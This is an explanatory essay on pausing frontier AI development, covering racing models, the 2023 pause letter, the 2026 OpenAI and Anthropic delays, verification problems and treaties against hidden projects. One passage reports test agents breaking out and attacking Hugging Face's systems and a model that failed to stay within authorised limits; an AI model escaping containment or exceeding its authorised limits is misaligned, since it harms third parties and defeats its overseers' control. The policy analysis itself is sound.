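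| Research share of the developer that slows | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if the same limit binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 percent | 35 percent | 20.1 months | 57 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 percent | 44 percent | 18.7 months | 65 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | 46 percent | 18.5 months | 68 percent | 52 percent |

When one developer nearly stops, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction it would get if the same limit applied to every developer. The rivals slow down because each now has an almost even chance of winning the prize, so another month's head start adds less to what it expects to earn, and it would lose more in a catastrophe.

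The rivals' slowing accounts for only a small part of the benefit. If they hadn't slowed, the risk would still have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent, because the developer that nearly stopped no longer adds its third of the danger. The rivals' slowing lowers the risk by only about four more percentage points and delays the final capability by just two months, since cutting the compute a developer puts into research reduces research speed by a smaller proportion.

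All of these inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that his developers would put half their compute into research. Even the direction of the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three developers slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer's business is worth without it, and speed up if the prize is worth less than that. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

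The model also leaves out what developers learn from one another, so rivals that depend on learning from the developer that stops would slow by more than the table shows.

Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow all developers to the pace they would keep under a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign competitors can read what they publish. Publication may therefore reduce the incentive to race at home while helping foreign developers who are behind.

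### When restraint is returned

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their development speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

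Take the simple case in which that risk has a constant yearly rate, λ. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate α − β, where α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at only g(α − β), where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, but there is no risk. The firms are better off pacing together if

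λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, joint pacing is better once the risk of disaster is at least 10 percent a year. One firm may still gain by racing alone, so that shared benefit is not enough to make restraint last.

Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and always hold back when it is high. At intermediate risk either can happen, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. A public pause might be most useful here, where it could change what a rival expects.

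In one model's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance above safety, then waits for safety to improve or its rival to catch up. A leader can therefore pause out of self-interest, but it should not expect a follower to pause until the two are about equal.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. If outsiders can see a new capability only when a firm deploys it, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. By contrast, Armstrong and his colleagues found that more information increased the danger. The difference makes sense, because information helps more when firms can respond to it later. Another 2026 model by the same two economists, in which firms that stop can't restart, also examines how quickly rivals observe each other.

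### The six-month pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent AI researchers and Elon Musk. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not agree quickly.

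No leading lab announced such a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, though it was still working on GPT-4. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its next flagship model. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, so no clearly better model was released during the six months, but this is not good evidence that the letter worked. Google was training a more powerful model throughout, and no one has shown that OpenAI planned its schedule around the letter. The letter asked all labs to stop together, which avoids the problem in Gan's model, but it gave no lab a reason to believe that the others would.

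### OpenAI stops, and others release models

In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents in its own tests had broken out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as it announced in August. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

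In September OpenAI went further and suspended training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company later cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported late that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

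Competitors showed little sign of slowing in response. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost that gathers reactions to the pauses, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

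Release dates are weak evidence of whether training has slowed, though. Developers may finish a model months before they release it, so a rival could have slowed its next training run in October while still releasing models it had finished in the summer. Conversely, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the model from the public but did not delay the first appearance of its capabilities, because the model already existed.

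Epoch AI's index doesn't provide much evidence either. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI had estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so progress had not slowed up to that release. But GPT-6 Astra came out before the September pause, so these scores don't reflect it. At 15 points a year, a two-week pause by the leader would lower the best score by at most 0.6 points, and a six-week pause by at most 1.7. An effect of that size would be hard to detect, because a single older model's score has differed by 0.4 points between editions of the index.

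### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January.

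Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. It is using the time to protect its model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and improve alignment (making models act as people intend). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to this work and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. Better security could also slow followers, so the work done during the pause may matter more than the delay itself.

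Anthropic's delay may not have been a response to OpenAI's September pause, even though Anthropic had told investors about its decision by 26 October, only about a month after OpenAI stopped. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, and both companies had just had serious security failures, so they could easily have reached similar decisions independently.

The new capabilities may arrive less than six weeks late. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. In Gan's model, even a complete six-week halt at the start of the 18-month stretch delays its end by only about 15 days, because compute keeps growing during the halt. This figure is only a rough guide to Anthropic's case,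 because the stretch begins with AI systems more advanced than today's.

### What did the delay cost?

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. His view is plausible. A model that tops Epoch AI's index typically stays there for about seven weeks, so a company could lose first place in the time Anthropic gave up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, six weeks now brings as much progress on these tasks as about 12 weeks did then.

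Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. In October, Amodei said he thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches. The case suggests that competitors used the time to catch up, although Anthropic already had the model.

Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has published how much revenue or how many customers their companies lost through restraint. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day he announced this delay. Tech Trenches notes that stock index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise may have had little to do with the essay. Investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would seriously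 harm the company.

If a rival is almost level, a pause can harm a company a good deal while delaying the technology very little. Amodei may therefore be entirely right about the harm, but that would not show that the technology was delayed by six weeks.

### Can anyone check it?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. Outsiders would see the same announcement if the company had already expected a shortage of chips or staff to delay pretraining until January.

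Some evidence predates the essay. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to improve protection against theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even the sceptical Tech Trenches believes that something changed. But the prospectus can't confirm what Anthropic would have done without its safety concerns.

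Another Anthropic rule is hard to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. A method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful, so two honest employees might classify the same experiment differently.

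The earlier results on hidden progress explain why this matters beyond Anthropic. A rival that can't verify a pause has less reason to pause too, even if it would prefer a slower race. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders described having to decide on their September pause without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

### What rivals copied

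Competitors have been much quicker to copy promises about oversight than decisions to slow down. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei asked the industry to improve frontier capabilities more slowly and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work.

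Embedded evaluators burden a developer less than a pause because it can admit them and keep training. They could also make a later pause easier by confirming when a training run starts and what a company does with its newest model. So far their access has been narrower than promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the labs have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outside evaluators can observe and warn but can't stop anything.

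A staff letter in July 2026 had made a similarly modest request, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. A request for better tools is much easier to endorse than the 2023 letter's request that companies give up six months of work, which none did.

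OpenAI's reply to Amodei's second essay followed the same pattern. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. It did not announce a new pause of its own at the time.

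OpenAI proposed measuring progress with *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests. It also promised to publish its own perplexity figures, even though competitors could learn from them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it.

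### From example to law

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, described four ways for developers to stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities. They could stop voluntarily under public pressure, agree to stop together, hire a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause for all of them, or be required to stop by law. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and each company chose its own conditions for resuming work. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic promised in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. The November delay had no such condition, but it was short.

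The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest AI companies have come to a joint commitment. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that makes sure they work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord contains no penalties and no mention of how fast the companies develop AI.

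Gan concludes that audits will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before by going faster. Audits could still reduce the danger by leading companies to do more safety work. In his model, if every developer puts 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, the risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent. The risk would fall further, but the developers also take compute away from customers to raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The model leaves out the income that customers bring, so it probably overstates how much compute real companies would take from them.

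The AI Futures Project proposes a legal minimum for compute devoted to safety, which the government would adjust as capabilities rise. Companies would have to publish all code and results from that compute, with limited exceptions, so a company that used it to improve its products would be giving the improvement to its competitors. This is a good way to avoid having auditors decide whether each experiment is really about safety, but it would do nothing about the rest of a developer's compute.

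Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and to let regulators block training or deployment when safety falls behind. He argues that only law can ensure every company complies. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that Amodei offers no safeguard against bad regulators and that large labs would end up writing the rules. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow could protect those companies, whether or not the rules slowed the race.

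A private agreement on speed would also have legal problems. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. A government could remove that obstacle, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold China back.

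Amodei's proposed waiting period gives a rough idea of how much competition limits voluntary restraint. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, but he wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If he and the company are sincere about both figures, Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long, provided its rivals had to wait too. They may not be sincere, because a company can safely ask for a strict law that it doesn't expect Congress to pass.

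## When does a partial pause raise the risk instead?

A pause can delay a dangerous technology and still leave the world less safe when the technology arrives. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, published on Astral Codex Ten, summarises a 2023 debate among researchers, forecasters and activists about whether to pause AI. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about whether a pause would help. The critics mostly accepted that a pause would slow somebody, but worried about whom it would slow and how it would end.

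### The careful stop and the careless lead

In *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have liked a worldwide pause but was much less sure about a partial one. He argued that a rule with enough loopholes becomes an "honor system" in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development, others race ahead, and protective work falls further behind. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in the subject.

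A partial pause raises the risk only if the developers that stop are more careful than those that continue, and the pause lasts long enough for the others to catch up. A rival company may need only weeks to do so.

An example from Carlsmith helps to show what losing the lead might cost. Suppose your country's AI would carry a 50 percent risk of human extinction if you built it first, and your rival's would carry 60 percent. If both of you slowed down, the risk would be 10 percent. Stopping alone then adds 10 percentage points of risk, but stopping together removes 40. If your restraint has a probability p of persuading the rival to slow down too, it reduces the risk of extinction when

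10p + 60(1 − p) < 50

which means p has to be more than one in five. If the rival were so reckless that its AI carried a 90 percent risk, p would have to be more than one half. A government that also cares who controls the world afterwards would want better odds still.

Karnofsky's own examples fit this reasoning. In one, the United States passes a law, with broad public support, against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models until scientists can put a convincing limit on the risks. He thought this would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined, and the law did nothing about chips or algorithms. In the other, a president imposes the pause by executive order, enforcement is spotty, and the next party in power will probably cancel it. He thought this would be bad, though he had little confidence in either judgement. Both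 pauses have large gaps, so the main difference is whether people expect the pause to last. He hoped a durable law would convince other governments that the threat was serious, which would raise p.

Carlsmith adds that a developer that drops out of the race can still do safety research and share the results. This reduces the harm if the remaining developers use it. A careless leader might ignore the research, so the better answer to Karnofsky's worry is a rule that binds careless developers too.

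### Can safety research advance without stronger models?

Nora Belrose, one of the main opponents of a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and that the theoretical work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of the early ideas had held up. Belrose also expected governments to require approval for safety projects, in case they made AI more capable, and thought this would slow the research considerably.

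A pause on training new models leaves researchers free to study the existing ones. Karnofsky thought even the models of 2023 could teach researchers a huge amount, and today's models offer far more to study. But some problems may appear only in stronger systems, so this answers only part of the objection.

Supporters of a "surgical pause" accept Belrose's point but would time the pause differently. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the best models to work with, and then pause for slightly less time than the leader is ahead. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years. But developers may not know how close they are to dangerous AI or how large their lead is.

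Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out when a pause does the most good. He uses the same 18-month stretch of development as in his other papers, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and leaves out rivals. If the leader later resumes at its old pace, each month of a short pause reduces the total danger by

mA − w

Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A is the hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard from running the current model for another month. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is 0.00235, so a month's pause lowers H by Am − w, or about 0.117. An early pause would still roughly break even if safety research were one-fiftieth as productive as Gan assumes.

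Pausing reduces risk less as development proceeds, because the model already running is more dangerous and less danger lies ahead. From month 15.9 onwards, pausing does more harm than good if safety research gets only its usual share of compute. Surgical pauses therefore leave little room for error. In Gan's scenario, capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, so a leader that waits for unmistakable signs of danger may stop too late.

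He also tested Belrose's point by letting stronger models make safety research more productive. A 12-month pause that moved research compute to safety still worked best when it started immediately, even when safety research became three times as productive by the end of the stretch. Waiting clearly helped only when half of the early safety knowledge also became useless along the way. In that case, the best time to start the pause was month 9.2, which gave a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

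On these assumptions, the need for strong models affects when to pause more than whether to. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose its productivity to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so his results aren't evidence against the view that safety research during a pause would achieve almost nothing.

### Work that moves to secret or uncovered routes

Belrose expected some laboratories in pausing countries to continue illegally by using computers abroad. She thought the least cautious researchers would join companies in countries without a pause, whose governments would welcome the investment. Other developers would look for gaps in the legal definition of a frontier model. For instance, they might keep a model below the parameter limit but make it use its parameters more efficiently.

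Work that moves can be more dangerous than the work it replaces. If the main worry is accidents, a pause still reduces the total danger as long as

leakage × relative danger < 1

where relative danger is how risky the moved work is compared with the same amount of work under the old conditions. At 14 percent leakage, the average in models of climate policy, the moved work would have to be about seven times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. At 57 percent, the top of the illustrative range for smuggled chips in China, less than twice as dangerous would be enough. So the objection is weak when little work moves and strong when more than half of it does.

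If a single advanced system could cause a catastrophe, the total amount of development matters less than how far the fastest evader gets. Small illegal laboratories would be a minor concern, because they would struggle to get enough chips and staff. A large government programme, like the Soviet biological weapons programme, would be a much bigger concern. Developers that use legal gaps are also close to the frontier, but they work in the open, so a government can see what they are doing and change the rule.

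David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause in the debate, argued that most treaties do some good even if they fall short of their aims. Alexander's example is the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty that renounced war, but this example will not persuade everyone. Manheim's proposal for export controls on chips bound for countries that don't cooperate is a more practical answer, but the controls would become less effective over time because chips get cheaper and better methods reduce the number a developer needs.

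### What happens when the pause ends?

Critics also worry that developers could train much larger models as soon as a pause ended, because chips would have kept improving and companies would have kept buying them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the danger is that one giant jump would replace gradual progress, which lets people find and fix problems in fairly simple systems.

Large rebounds after a pause seem to be rare in other technologies, though the naval evidence is hard to separate from the effects of war. AI may be more prone to them because customers would still use existing models during a training pause, so developers would have a reason to keep buying chips that they could later use for research.

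Gan's progress law can be used to calculate how much of the delay such a rebound would undo. If compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, then under his square-root rule, research speed at a given capability doubles every 12 months. The total research a developer could have done by month t is then proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

At full speed, the stretch takes 18 months, so it requires 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83 units of research. A leader that pauses for the first 12 months misses 2^(12/12) − 1, or 1 unit. The arrival month T has to leave room for both:

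2^(T/12) − 1 = 1.83 + 1

This gives 2^(T/12) = 3.83, so T is 12 × log₂(3.83), or about 23.2 months. The net delay is 5.2 months. The models' own contribution to research speed doesn't change this result, because that contribution depends on how capable the models are, and the leader passes through the same levels of capability with or without a pause.

The same calculation works for other lengths:

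| Pause at the start | Time from restart to arrival | Arrival if chips keep growing | Net delay | Arrival if chip growth stops during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | Month 18 | None | Month 18 |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months | Month 30 |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 months | Month 42 |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | Month 39.6 | 21.6 months | Month 54 |

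Because compute keeps growing during a pause, faster progress afterward cancels more than half of the delay from a one-year pause and about 40 percent of the delay from a three-year one. Longer pauses preserve a larger share of the delay, but progress is much faster when it resumes. After a three-year pause, the leader would make progress in less than four months that would otherwise have taken 18.

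If the pause also keeps the leader from adding chips, the leader restarts with the same compute as before and the whole delay remains. Slowing chip growth helps too. If compute doubled only once during a 12-month pause, instead of twice, arrival would move to about month 26.4 and the net delay would be 8.4 months. Karnofsky's ideal pause would have covered chip production, but most proposals leave it out because so many other industries need chips.

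The calculation can't be extended to long pauses, because companies with no new models to train would surely stop doubling their compute long before ten years had passed. If they did keep doubling it for ten years, the leader would complete the whole stretch in about a day after the pause ended. A large, fast restart is most plausible after a pause of a few years that everyone expects to end.

The leader also doesn't have to use all the compute it has accumulated. After a 12-month pause it has four times as much, so it can repeat its old path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. Gan shows that every later milestone then arrives exactly 12 months late, and the spare compute can go to safety research or customers. A government could require this kind of restart, but a company with rivals close behind probably wouldn't choose it.

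Whether a fast restart is more dangerous depends on an assumption about speed. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of each advance to a stronger one. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, because the leader would wait with a fairly safe model and then spend less time with dangerous ones. Under the same assumption, a pause that started after month 12.8 would raise that chance.

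This result assumes that an advance carries the same risk however quickly a developer makes it. If the risk of each advance rose in proportion to speed, the same 12-month pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent. Critics of a pause have good reason to expect risk to rise with speed, since hurried developers have less time to test.

### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

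Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause might never end. According to Astral Codex Ten, he pointed to the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests and to bans on genetic engineering, which began as temporary and became lasting. Regulation can also become strict enough to nearly stop an activity, as happened with the construction of nuclear power plants in the United States. Barnett thought an indefinite pause on AI would either end in a sudden restart or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

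Alexander thinks a world dictatorship is an unlikely result, because global treaties usually fail when countries don't sign them or when they don't work. He expects people to stop supporting a ban once it interferes with their laptops. In 2023 a forecasting tool he used predicted transformative AI in 2040, and even drastic limits on computing moved the date only to 2070. But he admits that people a century ago would not have believed California could almost stop building houses.

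A permanent pause would do serious harm if AI could prevent other disasters. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, but thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50 percent chance of being dead or in steep decline within 100 years. He used these guesses to argue for short, carefully designed pauses rather than none. But Karnofsky thought that decades of pauses and small advances might be appropriate. So people who fear a permanent pause disagree with its supporters partly about how much delay is too much.

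Preventing a permanent pause can conflict with preventing a sudden restart. A fixed end date keeps the pause from becoming permanent but lets development resume even if nobody is ready. Requiring developers to prove first that AI is safe avoids that problem, but they might never succeed. Karnofsky's version of a pause would allow a limited advance once people knew how to make it with negligible risk, then stop development again. This seems the best compromise, though regulators would have to be able to tell when the risk is negligible.

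### When the follower keeps racing

A rule can reduce the risk from the leader while increasing the overall risk to the world. Gan compared several rules with and without a follower that continues at full speed. One rule set a monthly risk ceiling, slowing the leader just enough to keep its estimated danger below a limit. Another required the leader to do its research with older models. Considered alone, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 75 percent to 65 percent under the ceiling and to 68 percent under the older-model rule.

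With the follower racing, the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country rose from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the older-model rule. The follower's contribution rose from 13 percentage points to 47 and 36, respectively. Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end, when its models are already very capable. The follower then gets close, and two dangerous programmes run side by side for longer.

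Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers worked better because they spread the delay over the whole stretch. But all these results depend heavily on what happens when the first country finishes. In Gan's main case, the danger from both programmes ends then, perhaps because the first country uses its AI to stop the other programme. In his alternative, the other programme continues until it finishes too.

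| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if both programmes run to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Monthly risk ceiling on the leader | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| Leader must use older models for research | 87 percent | 97 percent |
| Leader puts 5 percent of compute into research and 25 percent into safety | 41 percent | 86 percent |
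| Leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Both countries pause for 24 months and work on safety | 7 percent | 79 percent |

A mutual pause of 24 months appears to nearly solve the problem in one column but to help only modestly in the other. Gan calls the rule about the first arrival a substantive assumption and does not derive it from the model. The assumption is also demanding, since the winner would have to be able and willing to end a foreign programme without causing a disaster itself.

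The assumption also affects the finding that domestic rules can backfire. If both programmes run to the end, the ceiling makes almost no difference and the older-model rule helps slightly. The mutual pause is better than a race in both columns, so the conclusion that it helps is more secure than any estimate of how much.

### When is delay worth having?

The outcome depends heavily on how developers use the time. If the leader pauses for 12 months but uses all its compute to serve customers, Gan's estimate is 71 percent in the main case, compared with 29 percent if it works on safety. Slowing down can even be harmful when safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous models then run for longer. If safety research achieves nothing in Gan's scenario without a rival, minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and the older-model rule would raise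 it by 16.8.

Useful safety work need not take much value away from customers. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a leader could spend 7.5 months entirely on safety, then repeat its old development path with 40 percent of its compute still going to safety. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 8 percent. Customers would lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years, but only about 4 percent over five years.

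The leader also has to be far enough ahead to pause without being overtaken. In the model with a follower, if one country pauses for more than 12 months, the other can overtake it, whereas a mutual pause can last longer because neither advances. Losing the lead does the most harm when the new leader is less careful. It may do little harm if the two are equally careful, even though it is bad for the company or country that falls behind.

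Sharing safety research can make the outcome depend less on who leads. In Gan's model, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's full-speed rate. If the leader pauses for 12 months and both programmes run to the end, the chance of catastrophe is 94 percent. It falls to 62 percent if the follower learns at the leader's usual rate, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its own slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that pauses therefore has a strong reason to share what it learns about safety, even with a rival that refuses to stop.

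## How much secret development can an international AI pause withstand?

An international pause could stop the foreign rivals that limit how much a domestic pause can achieve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If the pause were enforced worldwide, the remaining developers would mainly be those working in secret. A small hidden project would probably need several years to reach the level at which everyone else had stopped, but a whole country's AI programme might need less than a year.

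### Two proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think developers are not on course to ensure the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at every mental task. Their draft treaty would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers had solved this problem, which might take decades.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and developers could use only methods from an approved list. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ calculations to improve one. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The treaty would also ban research that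 leads towards superintelligence and deny AI chips to countries that stayed out. Members could punish violators with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

The second proposal, Plan A, comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without their agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026). Under the pause, as Gan summarises it, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

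The draft treaty would stop progress near today's level, while Plan A would allow years of further progress first. A hidden project that began during Plan A's pause could start with much stronger models, perhaps including some that do research. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier partly for this reason. They argue that once AI can automate its own development, governments have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

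The proposals also treat research in nearly opposite ways. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports Plan A's openness because "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Openness would make it harder for participants to keep breakthroughs secret, but it would also give a hidden project everyone else's new methods. A research ban would deny the hidden project those methods, though inspectors would struggle to confirm that nobody was working on them.

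### A small hidden project

Suppose a pause freezes the frontier, and a hidden site can supply a share f of the compute used to train the best model. Better methods divide the compute needed for the same capability by g each year. The site can match the frozen frontier after

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g) years

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that g, the yearly improvement factor, has been about 3. At that rate, a site with 1 percent of frontier compute would take about 4.2 years to make the hundredfold improvement it needs, and a site with 10 percent would take about 2.1 years to make a tenfold improvement. If the pause slows progress to 1.5-fold a year, those times rise to about 11.4 and 5.7 years.

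A secret project becomes a new danger when it passes the frozen frontier, because other developers would already have models at that level. The table therefore also shows how long the project would take to reach a capability that needs ten times as much compute as the frontier did.

| Hidden site's share of frontier compute | Goal | Time if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Time if it falls 1.5-fold a year |
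|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Match the frozen frontier | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |
| 10 percent | Match the frozen frontier | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 percent | Tenfold beyond it | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |
| 10 percent | Tenfold beyond it | 4.2 years | 11.4 years |

Slowing research can therefore delay a hidden site longer than finding more of its chips. Reducing the site's chips from 10 percent to 1 percent adds 2.1 years at the usual rate of progress, while slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year adds 3.6 years even if the site keeps its 10 percent. But nobody knows whether a ban would slow research that much.

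The most serious weakness of this calculation is that it assumes steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another advance of that size would shorten the wait for the smaller site from 4.2 years to 2.4, or from 11.4 years to 6.5 in the slower case. Inspectors who saw methods improving threefold a year would have time to tighten the rules, but a sudden advance might give them little warning. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

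The calculation also leaves out changes at the hidden site. If the site doubled its compute every year, the 4.2 years would fall to about 2.6. It might also improve an existing model rather than train one from scratch. But if the pause stops most research elsewhere, the hidden project would have to discover better methods itself, with few chips and the usual difficulties of secrecy, and could easily progress more slowly than calculated.

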